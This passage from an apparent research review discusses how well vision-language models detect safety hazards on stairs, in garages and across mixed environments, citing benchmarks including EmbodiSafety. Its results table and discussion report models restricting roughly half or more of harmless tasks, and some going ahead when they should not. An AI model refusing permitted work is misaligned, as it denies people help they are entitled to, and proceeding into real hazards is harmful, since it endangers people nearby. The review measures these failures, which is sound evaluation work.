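Falls on stairs cause many injuries at home, but the main household tests have no miss rate for staircases. Most leave stairs out or don't label them, and TSHA labels them but has no published score for them.

The closest household evidence concerns trip hazards in ordinary rooms. GPT-5.5 found more than half of these hazards in Yao and colleagues' simulated home, but it may do worse on stairs, because a toy stands out less among the edges, shadows and perhaps patterned carpet of a staircase than on a plain floor.

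What a camera can see on a staircase also depends on its position. Steps are often about 18 centimetres high, so a camera one metre above the floor at the foot of the stairs is roughly level with the fifth or sixth step and can't see anything lying flat on the steps above that. From the top, the camera can see objects on most of the steps, but the start of the drop may look like a line across the floor. A test should therefore report separate miss rates for stairs seen from above and from below, with enough pictures of each.

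Engineers have also built stair detectors to guide blind people and mobile robots. Tests of these systems can show whether a camera system recognises a staircase or a drop in time. They don't necessarily show whether a VLM would notice a loose carpet or a missing handrail, since a system can find every staircase and still miss the hazards on it.

*Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains real pictures that include stairs, though from industrial sites rather than homes. Inspection robots made 5,013 recordings at 2,239 stops in tunnels, power facilities, sintering plants (where heat fuses powdered material into solid pieces), oil and gas plants, and the raised walkways beside coal conveyors. Annotators outlined 234 kinds of object, including staircases, and gave each recording a safety level.

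A researcher could use these labels to compare how well a VLM judges safety in pictures with and without stairs. Comparing pictures from the same site would keep the lighting and equipment similar. But the label marks an object rather than a kind of place, so a staircase far in the background counts as much as one directly in front of the robot. The researcher would first have to sort the pictures by the staircase's distance and direction.

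The dataset has some advantages over frames from home videos. The robots recorded by day and by night over several months, and never more than twice a day at the same stop. The average stop has just over two recordings, far fewer than the frames that TSHA takes from an average video. The recordings could still come from a small number of separate sites, because only 41 robots made them.

### Garages and workshops

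Choi and colleagues have 11 photographs of garages in their test set and about 290 generated garage examples in their training set. If a model judged all 11 photographs correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would still extend down to 74%. If six of the photographs showed a hazard and the model detected it in all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%.

The photographs would also need to cover different dangers. A garage may contain a car on a jack, a petrol can near a heater, a table saw without a guard and a shelf of pesticides. With 11 photographs, a developer would have at most two or three examples of each.

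Carbon monoxide is a different kind of problem because it is invisible. A picture can show a car in a closed garage, but often not whether the engine is running. A model would raise far too many false alarms if it warned about every parked car, and would miss a danger that can kill if it never warned. More photographs would not solve this. A fair test would either give the model other information, such as sound or a gas reading, or leave carbon monoxide out of the visual score.

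Industrial inspection robots already use other sensors besides cameras. The robots that supplied Liu and colleagues' recordings carry different sensors depending on the site, and in oil and gas plants the priority is detecting flammable or poisonous gas. The dataset pairs its pictures with infrared video, sound, temperature, humidity and gas measurements where the robot could record them. A household robot with only a camera would have less information in a garage than these robots have in a plant.

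The closest evidence about tools and vehicles comes from Zhou, who found that models raised false alarms about machines on building sites. Models may react similarly to a car or a saw in a garage, although a parked car is a much more familiar sight than an excavator. Photographs of tidy garages, with the petrol on a shelf and the saw unplugged, would be an easy way to test this.

### Homes, workplaces and public places in one test

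EmbodiSafety, by Cui and colleagues, covers homes, offices, industrial sites, clinics and public places, and tests newer models than either laboratory study. Its pictures come from generated videos. For each task, the model chooses whether the robot should go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. When shown a sequence of pictures, the model can also choose to have the robot recover from a mistake or hand over to a person. A decision counts as complete only if the model picks the right response, identifies any risk and proposes a workable next step.

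| Model | Complete decisions, single pictures | Harmless tasks restricted | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Complete decisions, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 49.2% | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 47.0% | 5.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 52.7% | 5.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 75.4% | 1.2% | 37.0% |
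| MiMo-Embodied 7B | 35.8% | 1.5% | 66.1% | 7.8% |

The two error columns are for single pictures. On those, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only four of the 1,092 tasks, so they are effectively tied. How the models fail matters more than this gap. Claude Opus 5.5 seldom went ahead when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions, but it restricted almost half of the harmless tasks. MiMo-Embodied, a small model made for robots, often made the first kind of error and seldom the second.

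The harmless tasks don't seem to be ambiguous. When three other experts labelled 50 of them without seeing the answers, the majority label matched the reference answer 96% of the time. The result also doesn't depend much on the use of GPT-5 to grade the explanations and plans. Replacing it with either of two other graders changed five models' scores by at most 1.5 points.

Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response in 72.6% of the single-picture tasks. In those tasks it nearly always identified the risk correctly, but about a fifth of the answers that did so had no workable next step or included too few of the necessary precautions. A model can therefore notice a hazard and still handle it badly, so testing only whether it can tell that a room is dangerous would miss these failures.

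Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 40,016 examples, which raised its share of complete decisions from 37.3% to 52.2% on single pictures and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. On sequences, the model no longer went ahead when it shouldn't have, but it restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks, up from 47.4% before training.

The appendix gives results by type of response but not by environment, so it can't show whether these models do worse in industrial sites than in homes. The developers chose an environment for every scene before generating it, so they could probably calculate results by environment from the answers they already have.

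They would have to standardise the results by type of response, because Claude Opus 5.5 made complete decisions in 82.4% of the single-picture tasks that call for refusal but only 45.9% of those that call for precautions.

EmbodiSafety also gives some idea of how far the laboratory results may be out of date. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4 and older Gemini models, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. Developers have since replaced all of these. (It is hard to tell which Gemini versions produced Sun and colleagues' results, because the paper's two results tables give different names for the same scores.) On Cui and colleagues' single pictures, GPT-6 Astra is 7 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is 11 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

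Current models would therefore probably score higher on the laboratory pictures than the published results. But the improvement may not extend to every kind of task, since GPT-6 Astra scored almost 4 points lower than GPT-5.5 on sequences. The improvement also doesn't show whether any gap between laboratories and homes has narrowed.

The studies differ in what they compare:

| Environment | Study | Items | Comparison group | Finding |
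|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Sun and colleagues | 164 tasks, 1,439 multiple-choice questions | People on the same tasks; no homes | GPT-5.2 rated 33% of high-risk tasks too low, people 5.5% |
| Laboratory | Chakraborty and colleagues | 1,207 generated pictures, 21 photographs | Text versions of the same scenes; no matched homes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 62 from pictures and 94 from text |
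| Staircases | Yu and colleagues | Number in the test set not published | Common rooms in the same test | No separate score for staircases |
| Industrial sites, some with stairs | Liu and colleagues | 5,013 recordings at 2,239 stops | Pictures without stairs; no homes | Labels that would allow a comparison |
| Garages | Choi and colleagues | 11 photographs, about 290 generated training examples | Other rooms in the same test | Too few photographs for a reliable score |
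| Homes, workplaces and public places | Cui and colleagues | 1,092 single-picture tasks, 540 sequences | No results by environment | Claude Opus 5.5 made 56.1% complete decisions on single pictures and restricted 49.2% of harmless tasks |
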